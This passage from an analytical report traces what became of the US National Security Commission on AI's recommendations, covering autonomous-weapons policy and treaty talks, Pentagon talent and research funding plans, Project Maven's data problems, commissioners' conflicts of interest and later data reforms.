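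The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had sued to open the commission's meetings, objected that the final report offered no binding limits for Congress to enact. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* warned that without such limits the technology would outpace regulation. The commission did recommend a task force to propose legal restrictions on AI, and it left open the possibility of regulating specific types of autonomous weapons once governments could verify an agreement.

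American diplomats continued to prefer voluntary rules. Gizmodo reported that at talks in Geneva after the final report, the US official Josh Dorosin rejected binding limits and proposed a code of conduct. In February 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on military AI that called for human control of nuclear weapons, rigorous testing, and the ability to shut systems down. By March 2024, 52 countries had signed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*. The declaration resembles the shared standards that NSCAI wanted, but the Pentagon did not mention the commission when it told Breaking Defense that its own policies had influenced the declaration.

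Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that any state could endorse the declaration and then violate its principles "with impunity". The commission's worry about empty promises therefore applies at least as strongly to the voluntary standards it favored.

### The directive, the treaty talks and the 2027 budget

On 25 January 2023, the Pentagon replaced the 2012 directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which kept the number 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it did not radically change the policy, and called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks. The new version does not prohibit any type of weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense, according to Task & Purpose's *In first update in a decade, the Pentagon plans for AI’s increased role in warfare*. Like the old one, it applies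 only to the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it therefore does not cover the CIA.

The argument about definitions has weakened somewhat at the United Nations. In September 2025 a group of government experts was still debating how to characterize the weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with an agreed set of elements for an international instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. The group did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, had already counted more than 70 governments ready to negotiate on the basis of the text.

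Governments then met in Geneva in November but failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks require consensus, so any one country can stop an agreement. The 128 countries in the underlying weapons convention settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Russia's conduct supports the commission's low expectations of it. But the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, so the outcome does not show whether Russia would comply with a treaty that Washington supported.

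At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Joni Ernst, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee on emerging threats, said that funding for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was going from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to a request of $55 billion for fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Not all of the money is for weapons that select their own targets. Undersecretary Emil Michael said that the group's work included drones and defenses against them, according to the official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026).

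Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the conflict with Iran. He gave the example of a space-based interceptor meant to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, which would leave a person very little time to approve the shot. He wanted the rules to reflect different levels of risk and expected them to change more often. At the same hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, described a bill she had introduced to keep a human involved in life-and-death decisions. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The commission had based its confidence on the procedures of 2021, so its case now depends largely on whether the next directive keeps the two high-level reviews.

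## Proposals on talent, money and data in the Pentagon

One chapter of the final report covered autonomous weapons, and much of the rest was about whether the government had the people, money and data to build useful AI. Freedberg's connection to the commission's work is clearest in this second area, because he interviewed the JAIC's director about data in 2019 and asked about the final report at a Pentagon briefing in 2021.

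### A civilian academy and a part-time corps

In *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, the commissioners called the shortage of skilled staff the greatest obstacle to being AI-ready by 2025. In their view, technologists stayed away less because of pay than because they expected, often correctly, that a government job would give them outdated tools and little meaningful work.

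The commission's first proposals, in March 2020, mostly worked within the existing personnel system. For example, the commission wanted faster security clearances and a trial of hiring people based on their past work instead of their résumés. By July it also wanted new institutions. In September, Commissioner Mignon Clyburn told a House panel that existing programs "will not bring enough digital talent" into public service, according to MeriTalk.

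NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* proposed a United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university that would train civilians for the whole federal government. Students would earn a four-year degree, intern at agencies and technology companies, and go through the security clearance process before graduating. They would then owe five years of civilian government service, starting at GS-7, a junior professional grade, according to Federal News Network. NSCAI modeled the academy on the five military service academies, which charge no tuition. Even if it had opened in fall 2021, its first class would have graduated in 2025, too late to help much in meeting the commission's own deadline.

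The National Reserve Digital Corps could have started sooner, since it was for people who already had technical careers. Members would work for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. That matches a military reservist's traditional commitment of one weekend a month plus two weeks a year. They would be special government employees, a legal category for temporary and part-time staff. In an interview with Eye on AI (2020), Clyburn also described a scholarship program for the corps, modeled on the one that pays for college in return for military service. NSCAI acknowledged that part-timers could not replace permanent staff. For permanent staff, it wanted each department to have its own Digital Corps, which would manage technologists' careers much as the Army Medical Corps manages doctors'.

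Congress does not appear to have created either the academy or the reserve corps, and the government has relied on smaller programs instead. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year. The US Digital Corps, a similarly named fellowship unrelated to the commission's plan, had 70 fellows in its 2024 class. LawAI's *US Tech Force* gives both figures in its analysis of a larger program under the second Trump administration. That program recruits technologists for one or two years with help from private companies. Such short terms bring people in quickly, but many will leave soon after learning how their agency works. The academy's five-year obligation would have reduced that problem.

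### Doubling the research budget every year

In March 2020 NSCAI asked Congress to double funding for non-defense AI research to $2 billion for fiscal 2021. Agencies had requested $973 million for fiscal 2020. The commissioners argued that universities could not keep up with the field. Over five years, federal funding for computer science had risen 12.7 percent while tenure-track positions had grown 118 percent, so more researchers were competing for each grant and some were leaving for industry.

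A year later, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) called for a far higher target of $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. Congress would reach it by doubling the budget annually from "the baseline of $1 billion in Fiscal Year 2020", but doubling at that rate would reach $32 billion in fiscal 2025, a year early.

| Fiscal year | Working back from $32 billion in 2026 | Doubling from $1 billion in 2020 |
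|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 2021 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 2022 | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $64 billion |

Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn* described the plan as five years of doubling, which fits a start in 2021. NSCAI gave a different figure for 2021, noting that the White House had proposed $1.5 billion for that year. The commissioners probably took a round number for 2020 and counted their five doublings from the year they were writing. The discrepancy matters less than the plan's timing, which put more than half of the total increase in the last year. Congress could have kept to the schedule until 2025 and still faced most of the cost.

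Some of the money would go through a new National Technology Foundation, which would turn research into usable technology. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* shows the foundation's budget rising from $1 billion in fiscal 2022 to $20 billion in fiscal 2026. The budget would cover AI and seven other fields, including biotechnology and quantum computing.

In 2020 the commissioners declined to name a separate AI spending target for the Pentagon until they had studied how the department ranked AI among its research priorities. In their final report they asked for $8 billion a year for AI research and development by 2025. Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, put existing spending at about $1.5 billion. That baseline depends on what counts as AI. The department's fiscal 2021 request included $800 million for AI development and another $1.7 billion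 for AI-enabled autonomy. The commission also wanted science and technology of all kinds to receive at least 3.4 percent of the defense budget.

Congress had just planned much slower growth in funding for civilian research. Under the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, the National Science Foundation's AI budget would grow from $868 million in fiscal 2021 to $1.06 billion in fiscal 2025. That is a 22 percent increase over four years, whereas the commission wanted funding to double every year.

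The government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. This is about a fifth of the $16 billion that the commission's schedule required by then. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, lists almost exactly the same amount, but as a budget request, and its agencies include parts of the Pentagon such as the Space Force. If CSIS used that figure, actual civilian spending was probably lower.

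Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024. CSIS argued that public research still matters because companies underinvest in work whose benefits they cannot keep for themselves, such as research on privacy or on how AI systems reach their answers.

### Freedberg's interview about dirty data

More money alone would not have given the Pentagon usable data. In November 2019, the month of the interim report, Freedberg interviewed JAIC director Jack Shanahan for Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s AI Problem Is ‘Dirty’ Data*. The archived story has no byline, but a Breaking Defense topic page credits Freedberg with a story with the same summary. Government Executive's *There’s a Big Obstacle to the Pentagon’s New Strategy to Speed AI* (2019) had already reported in February that the military would have to rethink how it handled data. But Shanahan, who had run Project Maven for two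 years, gave Freedberg an unusually concrete account of what went wrong.

Shanahan's team expected that training Maven's software to spot signs of terrorist activity would be fairly easy, because the military had tens of thousands of hours of drone video from real missions. But much of that video was on tapes in storage, and units routinely discarded old footage. "We had to physically go out and pick tapes up," Shanahan said.

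Civilian image libraries were easier to get, but their pictures were too clean. Software trained on sharp, well-lit pictures failed when smoke, haze or cloud obscured the view. It also failed on objects that were rare in its training images. Shanahan's example was camels, which were common where the drones flew but which the software could not identify from 10,000 feet.

People then had to label the shapes in the images as camels, trucks, buildings or weapons so that the software could learn the difference. Shanahan put the number of images at "tens of thousands, if not millions". A company could send such work overseas, but the Pentagon needed American citizens with security clearances. Intelligence analysts did some of it, but there were never enough of them, so Maven also hired cleared contractors. Staff first had to remove sensitive or very graphic footage.

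Maven still needed work after it reached the field. The first flights always turned up objects that were not in the training data, and Shanahan found that users lost faith in software if nobody updated it within six months. He admitted that Maven's accuracy was at first about 50-50. The JAIC also could not simply reuse Maven's software elsewhere. Shanahan said his team had tried using a program trained on ordinary camera images to analyze infrared images, and it did not work.

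The Air Force later had a similar problem with a target recognition program that did well in ideal conditions but failed after a small change. The headline of *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* puts the true rate at about 25 percent. An operator who relied on the program would have received confident but mostly wrong information, which is the danger Freedberg had described in his story on Danzig.

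To solve the problem, Shanahan preferred a few simple rules for describing data to a single imposed standard. The Pentagon already had more than a thousand data standards, he said, and did not enforce them all. He also wanted managers to treat data as part of a weapon's upkeep. The JAIC would also build a "common foundation", a cloud service through which anyone in the department could find usable data and proven software.

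### The digital ecosystem and the 2025 deadline

The commission proposed something similar but broader. In July 2020 it recommended a Pentagon-wide catalog of data and a shared store of AI software. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), a set of 66 proposals, combined these ideas into a "digital ecosystem". Developers across the national security agencies would log in to linked collections of data, software and trained AI models, and would have computing power and places to test what they built. The data could stay in many places, which suited Shanahan's dislike of a single standard.

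The ecosystem was central to making the Pentagon AI-ready by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines an AI-ready force as one whose members have basic digital skills and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. Work explained that the date was a response to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. He thought the United States risked falling behind unless it was competing fully by 2025. The commission asked the Pentagon to set performance goals for readiness by the end of 2021, but its own definition contains no number for judging whether the department had succeeded.

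The proposals would have eased some of Shanahan's problems. With a catalog, nobody would have had to hunt for tapes, provided that units had kept and listed them. The commission also wanted each part of the Pentagon to accept security approvals that another had already granted, which would have sped up the release of retrained software. The reserve corps might have helped to sort data, as the commission suggested.

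The ecosystem would have helped much less with missing and unlabeled data. A catalog cannot supply images that don't exist, such as missing pictures of camels, although NSCAI recommended research on using simulations to create training data. Staff with security clearances would still have had to label the images. Contractors also own much of the data inside weapons, and Shanahan said that "unlocking that becomes harder than anybody expected". War on the Rocks made the same criticism of the JAIC's common foundation, arguing that tools were not enough while so much of the department's data remained unusable or inaccessible.

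### Freedberg's question at the April 2021 briefing

On 9 April 2021, Work and Mike Groen, Shanahan's successor, took questions at the Pentagon about the final report. Freedberg asked one of them, although Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes it to Luis Martinez of ABC News. The moderator had called on Freedberg, and the speaker introduced himself by that name.

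Freedberg asked which recommendations the Pentagon accepted, which it did not, and which would need legislation. His examples were a proposed steering committee of senior defense and intelligence officials, the commission's targets, and an annex to the defense strategy. Groen said that nearly 100 recommendations were for the Pentagon to lead. He said the department was already acting on about half of them or slightly more, had no plan yet for a second group, and needed to study the rest. He couldn't think of any that the department disagreed with.

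Groen's answer was encouraging but vague. He praised the proposals on ethics, training and shared technology but did not assess any of Freedberg's three examples. He was also imprecise about numbers. A month earlier, he had said the JAIC was "already working on two-thirds" of the defense recommendations, according to Breaking Defense's *Get US ‘AI Ready’ By 2025* (2021), a story about a panel discussion with commissioner Katharina McFarland.

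Work was less satisfied and told Freedberg that the Pentagon was moving too slowly, seven years after its own advisers had urged it to get AI right. Later in the briefing, he warned against choosing only the most appealing recommendations, because the commission thought they would work only together.

### Commissioners with something to sell

Several commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from the proposals. The WIRED article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) noted that technology companies with executives on the commission were competing for Pentagon business such as JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing contract. Schmidt had invested in Rebellion Defense, a military software contractor. EPIC's *Playing Both Sides* reported that his financial disclosure to the commission ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues', and that the government had withheld all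 of it from the public.

Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, told Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security* that the commission was not independent, because its members were basically current and former leaders of big technology companies. Not every member fits that description, but those who do had a real conflict of interest. Shanahan had told Freedberg that the common foundation would need a department-wide cloud system, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sold cloud computing.

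Two commissioners, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from chapters 2 and 11 of the final report, which cover the Pentagon's technical foundations and the $32 billion research target, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Horvitz said he also stayed out of developing the recommendations on relations with the private sector, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. The reported abstentions do not include Andy Jassy of Amazon or Safra Catz of Oracle.

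The commission told its critics that it had consulted civil society groups and academics, Defense One reported. Steve Chien, the commissioner from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said the country needed universities, small businesses and traditional contractors as well as technology companies. Neither answer addresses the money, and a better defense is that some of the proposals would have made the government less dependent on suppliers. The commissioners rejected the idea that agencies should outsource all software development, and warned that an agency without its own experts could not judge what it was buying. But Congress seems not to have adopted the academy or the reserve corps, which would have supplied many of those experts.

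### Leadership and data since 2021

The commission had more success in changing the Pentagon's organization. Lawmakers put 19 of its recommendations into the defense act for fiscal 2021, a former spokesperson told The Batch for its article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. One made the JAIC's director report to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the department's chief information officer. The Pentagon soon merged the JAIC with its data office and other teams to form the Chief Digital and AI Office. In August 2025 the department placed that office under the undersecretary for research and engineering, which partly reversed the change the commission had won. Doug Matty, who headed the office at the time, had once told Freedberg that human approval need not slow the Army down.

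The new office took up several of the ideas Shanahan and the commission had shared. Craig Martell, who came from the ride-hailing company Lyft to run it, wanted every database to have a catalog entry and an official responsible for its quality. The data would stay with the people who understood it. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Fight tonight’ vs ‘Getting it right’*, he was also testing a data-labeling service but still described a patchwork of systems that could not share information even within one military branch.

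Shanahan hoped in 2019 that "painful data wrangling" might be much easier within a year. After leaving the JAIC, he acknowledged that it had underestimated the difficulty in its early efforts, according to *The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption* (2026). The article attributes the difficulty to divided ownership. An office could buy an AI tool, but it could not easily repair decades of records that belonged to different commands, services and vendors.

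Officials now say much the same about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In GovCIO's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*, Army and military health leaders said adopting agents depended on connecting separate stores of data.

Some of those data stores are in poor condition. Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026), in *Dirty Data*, examined Army records for 4,097 bulldozers and found more than 82 percent of the 196,516 entries useless. The records for about 62 percent of the machines had obvious errors, such as odometer readings that went backward. These records cannot represent the whole Pentagon, but tracking equipment is among the simplest military uses of AI, and the records were still unfit for it a year after the commission's deadline.
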